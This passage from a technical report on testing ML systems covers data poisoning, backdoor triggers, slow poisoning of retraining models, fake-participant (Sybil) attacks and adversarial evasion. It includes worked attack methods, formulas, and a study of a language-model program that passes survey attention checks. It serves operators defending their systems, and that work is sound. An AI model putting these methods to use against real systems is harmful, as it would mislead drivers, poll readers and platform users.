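Finding the direction in which to change each record is hard because the record affects the error only through training. The attacker has to multiply how the trained parameters shift when the record moves slightly by how the error shifts when the parameters do. In linear regression, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction at the end of training, and it must be zero again after the record has moved and the model has adjusted. This gives a set of linear equations for the shift in the parameters, so the attacker can find the direction without a trial training run. For neural networks, the attacker has to approximate the parameter shift.

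Jagielski and colleagues tested this on records of house sales, peer-to-peer loans and patients taking warfarin (a blood thinner). They used 1,400 records from each source, a third of them for training, with poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. In the worst case, the mean squared error rose to 155.7 times its value without poisoning.

They also translated the error into doses, which is useful because few people can judge a squared error. At a poisoning rate of 20%, one type of regression changed its recommended weekly dose by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. At 8%, the dose still changed by about 75% or more for half of the patients. These were calculations on old records, and no patient received the doses.

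The result of such a test depends heavily on how strong the tester's attack is. On the house data, at a poisoning rate of 12%, a method adapted from earlier work raised one model's squared error to 0.034, with prices scaled from 0 to 1. A second method started from the same point but also adjusted the false sale prices, and it measured the error on separate validation data instead of the training data. It raised the squared error to 0.369. An operator who had tried only the first method would have underestimated the possible error by a factor of about ten.

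A much faster attack was nearly as effective as the full search in several cases, and 11% more effective on one combination of model and data. It generates false records with the same averages and correlations as the genuine ones, pushes their values to the ends of the permitted ranges, and sets each outcome to whichever extreme increases the loss most. On the house data, it took about a tenth of a second, compared with over five minutes for the full search. An operator can easily run both attacks.

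Keeping the training data secret gave little protection. The researchers prepared poison on a substitute dataset and compared the resulting error with the error from poison prepared on the real training data. In ten of twelve comparisons, the error was between 11% lower and 30% higher with the substitute. In the other two, both on house prices, one result fell below that range and the other above it.

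### Flipped labels in activity recognition

The 2022 study by Shahid and colleagues applied label flipping to UCI HAR, a public dataset in which 30 volunteers carried a smartphone while walking, climbing and descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. About three quarters of the volunteers supplied the training data and the rest the test data. The researchers picked training records at random, gave each one a random wrong label and retrained four models with their default settings. Accuracy on the test volunteers fell as follows, in per cent:

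| Share of labels flipped | Small neural network | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94 | 86 | 92 | 96 |
| 1% | 93 | 83 | 92 | 93 |
| 5% | 77 | 65 | 84 | 83 |
| 10% | 71 | 63 | 80 | 80 |
| 15% | 39 | 35 | 56 | 55 |
| 20% | 27 | 27 | 45 | 45 |
| 30% | 19 | 18 | 27 | 27 |

Random forests and XGBoost held up better than a single decision tree, possibly because they combine many trees. At 30%, none of the models did much better than guessing among the six activities, which would be about 17% accurate.

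These losses are surprisingly large. If 30% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over five other activities, each wrong label accounts for only about 6% of an activity's records, while the correct one still has 70%. Even a model that memorised every training label should lose roughly 30 percentage points, not 60 or 70. Shahid and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. Their algorithm can try many random sets of flips and keep the most harmful, but they ran it with a single draw for speed, so a search for harmful flips does not explain the discrepancy. These results are a good reason to test label flipping, but a poor basis for predicting the loss in another system.

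A later experiment found a gentler decline. Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, used a radar system that recognises six hand movements, such as pushing, pulling and turning the hand clockwise. Flipping 20% of the labels at random reduced accuracy from over 96% to around 70%. They recorded 25 volunteers in six rooms and split the data by room, so the test shows how well the model works in a new room but not necessarily with a new person.

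They compared an ordinary neural network with one that uses contrastive learning, which trains the model to represent records similarly if they share a label and differently if they don't. The contrastive model was more accurate on clean data, at 97.9% against 96.4%, but its accuracy fell faster when labels were wrong, presumably because each false label corrupts many pairs of records. Choosing between the two on clean accuracy alone would therefore have meant picking the model more vulnerable to poisoning.

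Singha and colleagues also varied which labels they swapped. Random flips reduced average accuracy the most. Swaps between movements along the same path, such as push and pull, came second for the contrastive model, and swaps between unlike movements came last. But random flips affected all six movements and the other attacks only some of them, so measuring damage by average accuracy favours random flips. The ranking could be different for accuracy on a single movement. Swaps between similar movements can also help an attacker conceal the tampering, as Singha and colleagues point out, so the results for these swaps should be plotted separately.

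To flip labels, an outsider would need a way to change them. The UCI HAR researchers labelled their recordings from video, and a volunteer could not have changed those labels. Shahid and colleagues consider the risk in such controlled studies close to zero. They are concerned with crowdsensing, where phone owners submit both readings and labels, but they test the attack on laboratory data. With about 22 people in the training set, one dishonest volunteer would control 4 to 5% of the records. In a crowdsensing project with 10,000 equal contributors, controlling the same share would take 400 to 500 people, or one person with that many accounts.

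Singha and colleagues list other routes: the staff who collect and label the recordings, data bought from users or online platforms, and a contractor who trains the model. An operator exposed to none of these routes can give label flipping a low priority and concentrate on false readings. The curve would still be useful because it also shows how much accidental labelling mistakes degrade the model.

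### Planting a trigger

A successful backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact, so testing one requires a different pair of measurements. *TrojanTime* (2025), which studies backdoors in time series, uses clean accuracy (the model's accuracy on normal inputs) and attack success rate (the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's intended result). In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022), the attacker poisons a random 10% of the training data and uses a second neural network to design a separate trigger for each record. These varying triggers are harder to find than a fixed pattern.

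To test an activity recogniser, the operator could add the double flick of the wrist from the opening section to a small share of the training windows, label them all "walking" and retrain. The test people then supply windows with and without the flick. The operator also needs to run the windows with the flick through the model trained on clean data. If that model also labels them "walking", the altered records did not cause the result.

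In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) trained a network to make a small, different change to each motion-sensor input so that a classifier would give the attacker's chosen answer. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on UCI HAR, 98% on a second activity dataset with 24 people, and 91% on a system that recognises people by their gait. The gait system was trained on data from 98 people and tested on data from 20 others. Accuracy on unaltered inputs was 94.3% on UCI HAR and 95.7% on gait.

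All the classifiers in this study were trained on clean data, and the attacker cannot alter the training set. This report therefore classes the attack as evasion, despite the word "backdoor" in the study's title. The study does not show how many training records an attacker would need to poison.

Chathoth and Lee tried activation clustering, which looks for inputs that excite the network's inner layers in an unusual way, but it failed to separate altered inputs from normal ones. They also tried pruning, which removes connections in the hope of removing the backdoor. The attack's success rate stayed at 98%, while clean accuracy fell to 92.9% or 93.9%, depending on the method. Both defences look for traces of something planted during training. Nothing had been planted here, so their failure is little evidence of how they would perform against a real backdoor.

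Adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on altered inputs with their correct labels, can be used against evasion attacks. On the gait data, the retrained classifier correctly classified 94% of the old attacker's inputs, but a new attack network trained against it still succeeded 87% of the time.

Success rates also need a baseline. Chathoth and Lee count any misclassified input as a success, and by that measure random noise succeeded 67% of the time on UCI HAR. The noise was larger than their own changes, but the result shows that a high success rate can partly reflect a fragile classifier.

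### Steering a model towards a chosen result

Some attackers want a particular model rather than a bad one. A driver who wants an empty road, for example, gains more from a traffic model that consistently overestimates congestion on that road than from one that is wrong everywhere. A transport-engineering group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, write this as

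choose x to minimise |S(x) − y*|, with ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ,

where x̄ is the original training data, x the altered data, S(x) the model that training on x produces, and y* the model the attacker wants. The limit δ keeps the changes small, and further limits keep speeds and distances physically possible.

Traffic models often include rules, such as minimum and maximum green-light times. These rules can put a kink in the relation between data and model, like the kink in |x| at zero, where the slope on the left differs from the slope on the right. The usual search needs a single slope and can stall there, so Wang and colleagues use the one-sided slopes. Their method repeatedly finds the training record with the most influence, moves it slightly in the most useful direction and retrains.

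One test attacked a model that uses a car's sideways speed and its distance to the car in front to predict lane changes. Trained on unaltered records, the model gave these inputs weights of −7.64 and −13.34. The goal was to make the two weights equal. The attack succeeded after slight changes to four training records, which visibly moved the line separating lane changes from other driving.

A real attacker would have little reason to want equal weights. The paper does not give the model's accuracy afterwards or the number of training records, so the share of records that those four represent is unknown. The proof that the method reaches its target assumes that the permitted changes can reach that target. It also assumes that the problem is mathematically well behaved, a condition that neural networks do not normally meet.

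The experiment is still a reason not to measure exposure only by the share of records an attacker could alter. The attacked model was a support vector machine, whose dividing line depends mainly on the few records closest to it. A tester who corrupts records at random will rarely hit those. An operator can estimate the influence of individual records by removing or slightly changing each one, retraining the model and measuring how far the output moves. If the most influential records come from roadside sensors that anyone can reach, the low overall share of such sensors provides little reassurance.

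### Slow poisoning of models that retrain themselves

In the attacks so far, the attacker had one chance to corrupt the data, but many systems retrain on their own incoming readings to keep up with new users or changing seasons. Jagielski and colleagues argue that this makes poisoning easier. For example, if a medical model learns from patients' devices, someone with a few devices could submit false measurements. The water-plant attack by Kravchik and colleagues also exploited retraining, shifting the detector's baseline for normal readings step by step.

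Slow poisoning exploits a check that compares new data with the current model. Suppose the weather service relearns its mean every week from that week's readings alone, and rejects anything more than 10 degrees from the current mean. The service now rejects a false reading of 40 °C but accepts one of 30 °C. The accepted reading raises the mean slightly, which raises the next week's limit, and the attacker then submits readings at the new limit.

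How far the attacker can move the mean depends on their share of the incoming readings, because the genuine readings keep pulling it back. If there are many readings and they follow a bell curve, one can calculate the mean week by week. An attacker with 5% of the readings can raise it to about 20.7, where it stays. With 20%, it settles at about 23.8. With 30%, it never settles: it reaches about 30 after eight weeks and nearly 34 after ten, then climbs faster.

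The check causes the change in behaviour. As the permitted range moves up, it starts to exclude genuine readings from cold days, so false readings make up a growing share of the rest. In this example, the behaviour changes when roughly a quarter of the readings are false. A test that stopped at 20%, or after a single round of retraining, would have missed the change.

A model that adapts to one person has no honest majority of training records to limit an attack. If a watch learns what is normal for its wearer from the wearer's own movements, a wearer who attacks the model supplies 100% of the records, and each round can move the model as far as the check allows.

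An attacker often has to move the model more slowly to avoid detection. Maisuria, Ohsita and Murata (2024), in *Demonstrating Data Poisoning Attacks on ML Models with Multi-Sensor Inputs*, poisoned an attack detector for one stage of the SWaT water-treatment plant through only some of its 13 sensors and actuators. The detector flagged the false data when they tuned it for maximum effect. Tuning it to stay hidden weakened the effect, although poisoning a longer stretch of data made up for some of that. Non-security systems may allow much larger steps, since many have no detector.

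An operator can test how far slow poisoning could move a model by replaying old data. Each run starts from the same archived model and retrains it on the readings that followed, in order, using the live system's checks and retraining schedule. One run uses the original readings, and the others add different shares of false readings just inside the limit. After each round, the tester measures the model's error on a fixed set of trusted readings that is never used for training. The damage is the difference in error between the poisoned runs and the clean one, since models also drift without poisoning. The operator can use the number of rounds before the error becomes harmful to estimate roughly how often somebody needs to compare the live model with an older one.

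Researchers can seldom run this test on realistic data. Petrovic points out in *PhD school*, a plan for doctoral research on poisoned sensor data, that operators of safety-critical systems such as water networks rarely release their recordings. Researchers therefore often have to generate artificial ones, which obey the physics but may miss the complications of a real site. Operators already have the real recordings, including the broken sensors, gaps and odd seasons that determine how wide the checks have to be.

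## Testing what fake participants can do to pooled data

Traffic maps, recommenders, streaming charts and online surveys take data from almost anyone who joins, so an attacker can join many times and appear to be many people. The attacker does this without breaking into the system or changing anyone else's records. Each fake participant may follow every rule and send only records that a genuine person could have sent.

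To test such a system, the operator adds fake contributors to a copy of the data instead of altering existing records. The operator then finds the smallest number of fakes that changes a decision, such as the route a navigation app recommends or the winner a poll predicts.

### Thirty phones on a clear road

A traffic map estimates the speed on a stretch of road from the phones travelling along it. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 50 km/h and an attacker adds 30 phones that report 5 km/h. The average becomes

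(20 × 50 + 30 × 5) / 50 = 23 km/h,

and the map shows a jam on a clear road. The median would be even worse, at 5 km/h, because the fakes are in the majority. With only ten fake phones, the mean is 35 km/h and the median is still 50.

The effect of fake phones also depends on how the service calculates the average. Suppose 20 real cars are moving at 50 km/h and 30 fake phones report 5 km/h. Averaging the speeds gives 23 km/h. The service might instead average the time each phone takes per kilometre, which is 1.2 minutes at 50 km/h and 12 minutes at 5 km/h. The mean is then 7.7 minutes, or about 8 km/h. If an attacker wants to hide a real jam, with 20 cars crawling at 5 km/h and 30 fake phones reporting 50, averaging speeds gives 32 km/h and averaging times gives about 11. Averaging times therefore makes a jam easier to fake and harder to hide, so a tester should try both attacks.

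The average covers one road at one moment, so a service's millions of other users do not dilute the fake data. At night, with two real cars on the road, three fake phones produce the same 23 km/h. The test should therefore start with the smallest pool that can affect a decision. It should also run on archived data, since fake phones on the live map could mislead real drivers.

In early February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert released a video in which he pulls a handcart holding 99 second-hand smartphones while Google Maps turns the street from green to red. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), each phone had its own SIM card and was navigating with Maps. Weckert found that no jam appeared if the cart stopped, possibly because the service treats stationary phones as parked.

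Most of these details come from Weckert himself. Google did not dispute the demonstration in its statement to reporters. It said that Maps could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but could not yet recognise a handcart, and it did not confirm how the phones had produced the jam. It is unknown how many genuine drivers were on those streets, or how few phones would have worked. A later interview with Android Authority describes 99 as a symbolic number, so it is weak evidence of the minimum. The description of the work for the Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award* says that it diverted cars, but there seem to be no published traffic counts to support this.

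An attacker may not need a cart of real phones like Weckert's. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2016), Gang Wang and colleagues simulated phones in software and used them to report false congestion to the navigation app Waze, which then changed the routes it suggested. Simulated phones cost less than real ones, and they would be harder to spot than Weckert's because they need not travel together.

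### How fake profiles promote an item

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which suggests items to a person because people with similar histories chose them. A fake profile promotes an item by linking it to items the intended audience already likes.

A simple recommender might measure how closely two books are related by

similarity = (buyers of both) / √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second).

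Suppose 200 people bought a popular gardening book, and two other people bought an obscure book that the attacker wants to sell. The similarity between the two books is zero. Ten fake accounts then buy both books, and the similarity rises to 10 / √(210 × 12), or about 0.20. A genuine gardening title with 400 buyers, 40 of whom also bought the popular book, scores 0.14. Anyone who buys the popular book may now see the attacker's book above the genuine one.

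Modern recommenders learn such links with trained models, so the attacker has to search for effective profiles. This is the two-level problem from the previous section. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this search easier by using an intermediate item. The attacker trains a substitute recommender on public data and looks for an item that is easy to promote to the intended audience. The fake profiles then promote that item and pair it with the one the attacker wants to sell. The paper calls the intermediate item a trigger, but unlike a backdoor trigger, it doesn't require the attacker to put anything into a live input.

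One test used Amazon book data with 21,965 users and 20,679 books. The attacker could see half of the users and added ten fake accounts, less than 0.05% of all users. Before the attack, the promoted book appeared in nobody's top 20 recommendations. Afterwards, it appeared in the top 20 for 1.14% of the targeted readers, a group with similar tastes. With five fake accounts, the figure was 0.38%. An earlier attack method had no effect with ten accounts.

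These percentages represent very few people, although they are high for so few fake accounts. The results for this group are all multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.14% probably means about 12 of 1,050 readers, or roughly one per fake account. In a similar test, the book's average position was still worse than 19,600th out of 20,679. The attack pushed it into a few people's top 20 but left it near the bottom for almost everyone else. An operator who monitored only the average position would probably miss the attack.

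The attack worked less well on a less uniform audience. When the target was a random third of users, ten fake accounts got the book into 0.40% of top-20 lists, and five got it into 0.01%. On a dataset of film ratings, three fake accounts raised the rate from 5.4% to 6.5%. Part of that increase could be chance, because the rate without an attack differed by almost half a percentage point between two sets of runs.

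Keeping the recommender's design secret gives some protection. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an older attack that raised the promoted items' appearances by 32% on the model it was designed for, but by only 16 to 22% on three others. Mao and colleagues' attack transferred better to other models. They designed the fake book buyers on one type of model, and the same profiles reached 0.76% of the targeted readers on each of two others.

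Mao and colleagues point out that they used public research data and did not have to get past registration limits or bot detection. Their study therefore measures what fake accounts can do once a platform has accepted them. Other researchers are trying to make fake accounts more likely to be accepted. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) adds written reviews to the fake ratings. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses software agents to run the accounts as a group that slows down when the platform seems to be suppressing it.

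### A prosecuted case of streaming fraud

Between 2017 and 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, made money from fake listeners. He ran thousands of accounts on services such as Spotify and YouTube Music, and used software to play songs he held the rights to. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reports that he had up to 10,000 accounts at a time. According to the radio station WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), Smith recruited people in the United States and abroad to register accounts under invented names, and paid for the accounts with debit cards he had obtained under false pretences.

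The services looked for sudden jumps in the plays of a single song, so he needed to spread the plays over many more songs than his own catalogue held. From about 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied him with songs, eventually hundreds of thousands of them.

In April 2023, Smith's songs received 81 million streams from YouTube Music family plans, while Taylor Swift's entire catalogue received 9.3 million. If he had spread those plays evenly over 200,000 songs, each would have had about 13 a day, too few to look suspicious. The fraud is obvious only if someone totals the plays for each payee. The accounts were also unusually active. With at most 10,000 of them, 81 million plays in a month is an average of at least 270 per account per day, or more than 13 hours of three-minute songs.

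Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). WFAE reports that he must also pay back almost $8.1 million and spend two years under supervision after his release. The figure of more than $10 million in some 2024 reports comes from the original indictment.

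It was the first criminal case of its kind in the United States. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* mentions an earlier one in Denmark, where a court sentenced a man to 18 months in March 2024 over 689 tracks.

Smith wanted royalties, which depend on play counts. The case is good evidence that one person can keep thousands of fake participants running for years on services that actively look for them. Play counts also feed charts and recommenders, so the false plays may have affected what other people heard. Prosecutors did not need to establish that, so the case is not evidence about recommendations.

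### Survey respondents who do not exist

Online surveys usually pay a small fee, which attracts some people who answer carelessly or more than once. Researchers therefore add attention checks, such as an instruction to tick "strongly disagree" on one line. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood built a program that passed 99.8% of standard checks. It uses a language model to answer as an invented person with a particular age, education and political outlook. It stores its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, and matches the style of its written answers to that person's education.

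The program can also follow instructions to favour one side. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents, costing about five cents each, would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

These numbers are so low because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a lead of two percentage points is a lead of 30 people, so 31 fakes who all choose the other candidate reverse it. Such a lead is well within ordinary sampling error, so a careful reader would not treat it as a firm prediction. Nobody inserted fake respondents into these polls, and the calculation does not show how many a survey company would have rejected on other grounds, such as a shared internet address.

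Weighting can increase the effect of fake respondents, because pollsters give more weight to people from groups that are under-represented in the sample. If young men without a degree count three times, ten fake respondents who claim to fit that description have the effect of 30. A tester should therefore give the fake respondents the most heavily weighted profile.

### Why privacy protection can enlarge the attack

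Some services collect sensitive data under local differential privacy. Each user's device randomises the answer before sending it, so the service never sees the true answer. This protection can also give fake participants more influence over the pooled results.

In the simplest version, for a yes-or-no question, the device sends the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer with probability 1 − p. The privacy parameter ε sets p:

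p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, p is about 0.731. Even if everybody's true answer is "no", about 26.9% of the reports will be "yes". The service knows this and corrects for it:

estimated share = (reported share − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269).

The correction subtracts the expected false "yes" reports and divides the remainder by 0.462. For genuine users, this gives the right answer on average. A fake participant can skip the randomisation and always send "yes". Each such report adds (1 − 0.269) / 0.462, or about 1.58, to the estimated count, while a genuine "yes" user adds 1 on average. If nobody's true answer is "yes" and 5% of the participants are fakes, the estimate is 0.05 × 1.58, or 7.9%. Without privacy protection, the same fakes would have produced an estimate of 5%.

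Stronger privacy means a smaller ε and more noise, so the correction has to stretch the data further:

| ε | Weight of a fake "yes" | Estimate with 5% fakes, true share 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1.58 | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.54 | 12.7% |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 52.5% |

The service cannot pick out the fakes from their individual answers, because more than a quarter of honest "no" users also send "yes". This uncertainty protects the honest users. A fake who answers "yes" but lets the app randomise that answer has only the ordinary weight of 1.

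Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data*, tested attacks on systems where people report whole journeys. Their attack, TRAP, is designed to make chosen stretches of route look popular, which a travel company might do to promote its tours. Trying every possible journey would take far too long, so TRAP builds each fake journey one point at a time. It keeps the journeys that contain the most valuable stretches, or are about to complete one, and drops the rest. Consecutive points must be close enough to travel between, and no two fake participants report the same journey.

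The main experiments tested four ways of collecting journeys privately, on seven sets of real or simulated movements with up to about 5,000 journeys each. Fake users made up 20% of the total. When they bypassed the randomisation and sent finished reports, the score for the chosen stretches rose more than fourfold. The score is the number of times each stretch appears multiplied by its length, so a fourfold rise does not mean that the route would be recommended to four times as many people. When the fake users let the app randomise their journeys, the score usually rose only slightly and sometimes fell.

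The effect of privacy depended on which of the four collection methods the service used. In two, the service collects randomised fragments and reconstructs typical journeys from them, and stronger privacy helped the fake participants, as in the yes-or-no example. In the other two, users send complete journeys and the service applies no correction, so bypassing the randomisation worked equally well at any privacy setting. An operator therefore needs to check for a correction step before assuming that privacy will amplify an attack. The results showed no clear pattern for ε between 0.1 and 5. The pattern became clear only when the researchers varied ε over a very wide range, from 1 up to 1,000 in most cases. At ε = 10, a report can already be 22,000 times as likely under one true answer as under another, which gives little privacy.

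Hsu and colleagues tried two simple defences. The first removed journeys made up almost entirely of very common points, because they expected fakes to repeat the attacker's favourite places. It weakened the attack slightly in most cases but strengthened it in others, probably because it also removed genuine travellers who passed through busy places. The second defence, available for the two methods with a correction step, turned the estimates back into valid probabilities, with none below zero and a total of one. It had little effect and sometimes helped the attacker. More careful defences might do better.

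A 20% share of fakes is also a lot. Hsu and colleagues justify it by the low price of accounts, which they put at about $0.03 for a phone-verified Google account and $0.30 for one on Facebook or X. At the lower price, the 1,250 accounts needed against 5,000 genuine users cost less than $40, and the 250,000 needed against a million cost $7,500, not counting the cost of running them. The researchers only tested shares between 15 and 25%, so their results don't show how much a 1% share could achieve.

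### Users who coordinate openly

Real people can also agree to change their data together. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) stud
ies how large a group must be to influence a platform's model this way. In one strategy, each member adds the same unusual signal to their own records and gives those records a chosen label. For example, freelancers might all insert a rare character into their CVs and list the same skill. The group succeeds if the platform's model, trained on everyone's records, then assigns that skill to any CV containing the character.

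Let α be the group's share of the users, and ξ the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal. For a model that always picks the most likely label, the success rate S is at least

S ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α,

where Δ, at most 1, measures how strongly ordinary records with the signal point to a different label. The group's records compete only with other records that contain the same signal. If the signal is rare, a small group can outnumber them.

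If the signal occurs in one ordinary record in 10,000 and Δ takes its worst value of 1, the group needs about 0.1% of users to guarantee a 90% success rate, or about 1,000 people on a platform with a million. If the signal occurs in 1% of ordinary records, the group needs about 9%. The full result includes an extra term because real models do not always pick the most likely label. Hardt and colleagues also did more than two thousand training runs on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform, where groups of about 1% or less could control the output for CVs with the signal.

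This is technically a backdoor, but it is less obvious that the people behind it are attackers. Each member is a real person with one account who changes only their own data. They may have no other way to influence a platform that sets their pay or decides who sees their work. The platform would call the change poisoning because it makes the model worse by the platform's measure, but the members may never have agreed to that measure. The same question about legitimate manipulation came up with the threat model.

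Groups of real people can also do harm. Residents who report invented accidents to keep traffic off their street may have only one account each, but they mislead drivers and push the traffic onto somebody else's street. It helps to ask separately whether each account belongs to a different person, whether the records are true, and who is harmed. Fans who agree to play a song they like pass the first two tests, whereas Smith's accounts fail both. An operator who labels all of these groups "coordinated behaviour" will silence some genuine users.

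### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to make accounts harder or more expensive to create. A service can ask for a phone number, a payment card, an identity document or a waiting period. Whether this deters an attacker depends on how much each account can earn, which can be a lot. Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots* cites an email in which Smith estimated 661,440 plays a day and $1,207,128 a year, or about half a cent per play. At that rate, an account with 270 plays a day earns about $40 a month, so a price of three cents per account would not deter an attacker. Stricter requirements also drive away genuine users, especially poorer people and those without identity documents. If half of the genuine users leave, the same number of fakes makes up nearly twice the share of accounts. Survey companies can recruit people by post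 from a list of addresses, which makes it much harder for fake participants to enter but costs far more than an open online panel.

Device attestation uses a key in a phone's hardware to sign a statement that the phone is genuine and runs an unmodified copy of the app. This should stop most simulated phones. It could also help with privately collected data, because an unmodified app always randomises the answer. In the yes-or-no example, the weight of a fake "yes" drops from 1.58 to 1, and TRAP would be limited to the weaker form of its attack. Hsu and colleagues did not test this. Attestation would not have stopped Weckert, whose phones were real and apparently ran the ordinary app. It also excludes people with old or modified phones, and makes the service dependent on the phone's manufacturer.

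A service can also look for groups that act alike, such as Weckert's 99 phones, which moved along the same street at the same speed, a few centimetres apart. Gang Wang and colleagues proposed that phones keep a verified record of other phones they have been physically close to. Over time, genuine phones build up a large network of these encounters, while simulated ones remain isolated. The drawback is that the service then holds a record of who was near whom.

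Genuine people also act alike, for example on a bus, in a school class filling in a survey, or on the day a popular album comes out. False alarms are a serious problem when fakes are rare. Mao and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual combinations of items in a profile. Given one fake and one genuine profile, it rated the fake as more suspicious 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But if the operator of their book recommender blocked the most suspicious 1% of accounts, it would block about 220, of which at most ten could be fake. Attackers could also make the fakes harder to detect by pairing the two books in only 30% of the fake profiles, which lowered the detector's 72% to 61% but roughly halved the effect of the attack.

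An established detector did worse than guessing on the same attack, scoring 22% at best, because it consistently rated the fakes as less suspicious than genuine users. Reversing its ranking would have made it useful, but an operator would have to know some of the fakes already to notice that the ranking was backwards. Operators therefore have good reason to plant known fakes in a copy of the data before relying on any detector.

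Checking who benefits can work better than checking the accounts. Smith could spread the plays over any number of songs, but the royalties had to reach him. This needs some care, because a rival could buy obviously fake plays for another artist's song to get it removed.

Finally, a service can limit each contributor's weight. If a traffic map counts phones that move together as one vehicle, the 30 phones in the first example count once, and the average is (20 × 50 + 5) / 21, or about 48 km/h. The limit also improves accuracy when there is no attack, because a bus carrying 40 phones counts as one vehicle. It fails if the phones move separately, for example if the attacker gives them to 30 cyclists.

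Limits on weight work best together with a price per account. If an account can contribute at most w plays a month, each worth v, the attacker makes a profit only while

w × v > price per account.

Suppose a streaming service counts no more than 50 plays per account per day. At half a cent per play, an account earns at most $7.50 a month, so an attacker who pays $11 for an individual subscription loses money. A family plan that covers six accounts for $18 costs $3 per account, so the attacker still makes a profit unless the service applies the limit to the whole plan. That would leave each member of a genuine family of six with about eight counted plays a day, and the musicians they listen to would not be paid for the rest.

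## Testing how far false live readings can move the output

In an evasion test, the operator takes recorded inputs with known correct outputs, alters them within the limits in the threat model, runs them through a copy of the live model and measures how far the output moves. This requires no retraining, so the operator can try many more attacks than in a poisoning test.

### A hundred small changes

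Changes that are too small to notice individually can add up to a large one. Suppose a road tunnel has 100 pollution sensors. A controller multiplies each reading by 0.1, adds up the results and closes the tunnel if the total exceeds 5. An attacker who wants the tunnel closed raises every reading by 0.05, and the total rises by

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The total rises from 4.7 to 5.2, and the tunnel closes. If each reading normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, a change of 0.05 is a quarter of a standard deviation, so no single sensor stands out. If a sensor had a negative weight, the attacker would lower its reading instead.

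Random errors of the same size do much less harm because they mostly cancel out. If each reading were off by 0.05, up or down at random, the total would typically be off by

0.1 × 0.05 × √100 = 0.05.

With 100 equally weighted readings, the attack moves the total ten times as far as random noise of the same size typically would. This ratio is the square root of the number of readings, so it would be 100 with 10,000 readings. A model can therefore cope well with noisy sensors and still be easy to attack, and an operator who tests it only with random noise will underestimate the risk.

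An attacker who holds only some of the sensors can do proportionately less. With 30 sensors, the same small shift moves the total by 0.15, and with ten sensors by 0.05. To get the full 0.5 from ten sensors, the attacker would have to raise each reading by 0.5, or two and a half standard deviations, which is much easier to notice. In general, the largest possible change is

ε × (sum of |w| over the sensors the attacker holds),

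where ε is the largest shift per reading and |w| is the size of a sensor's weight. If ten sensors near the entrance carried half of the total weight, those ten alone could move the total by 0.25. It is therefore better to add up the weights of the exposed sensors than to count them.

### Searching for the harmful direction

The weights of a linear model show which way to push each reading. In a neural network, the effect of one reading depends on all the others, so it has no fixed weight. An attacker who has the model can instead calculate the gradient, the slope of the model's error with respect to each input value. The software that trains neural networks already computes similar slopes, so the calculation is usually quick.

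The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient in a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y)),

where L is the model's loss for the input x and the correct label y. Each value moves up or down by ε, whichever increases the loss. Applied to the tunnel controller, this gives exactly the attack described above. In a neural network, the slopes change as the input moves, so the basic iterative method takes many smaller steps, recalculates the slopes after each one, and pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from where it started. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer moves in the direction that reduces the loss for that answer.

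Someone who cannot see inside the model can estimate the slopes by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing the scores, which takes many queries. They can instead prepare the attack on a substitute model.

A tester can apply the threat model at every step of the search by changing only the readings the attacker could reach and keeping them within the sensor's range. As with poisoning, a weak search can make a model look robust, so it is worth trying several methods.

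### Attacks on activity recognisers before 2025

*Adar* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2019) reports early tests of evasion attacks on activity recognisers that use wearable motion sensors. Simple attacks reduced the accuracy of one neural network from 95.1% to 3.4%. For a convolutional network, a type that can learn directly from the raw signal, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 16.8%.

They also tried adversarial training, which teaches the model the correct answers for altered inputs. The usual way to write this is

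choose θ to minimise the average of max L(θ; x + δ, y), with δ within the limit,

where the maximum is the worst change the attacker could make to each training input. In practice, the developer finds that change with a gradient search, so the training protects best against attacks that resemble the ones used in it. In *Adar*, adversarial training improved the network's performance on altered inputs by 49.1% in the worst case and reduced its accuracy on clean inputs by 13.2%.

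If both figures are percentage points and all errors cost the same, the trade breaks even when a share p of the inputs are attacks, with

49.1 × p = 13.2 × (1 − p),

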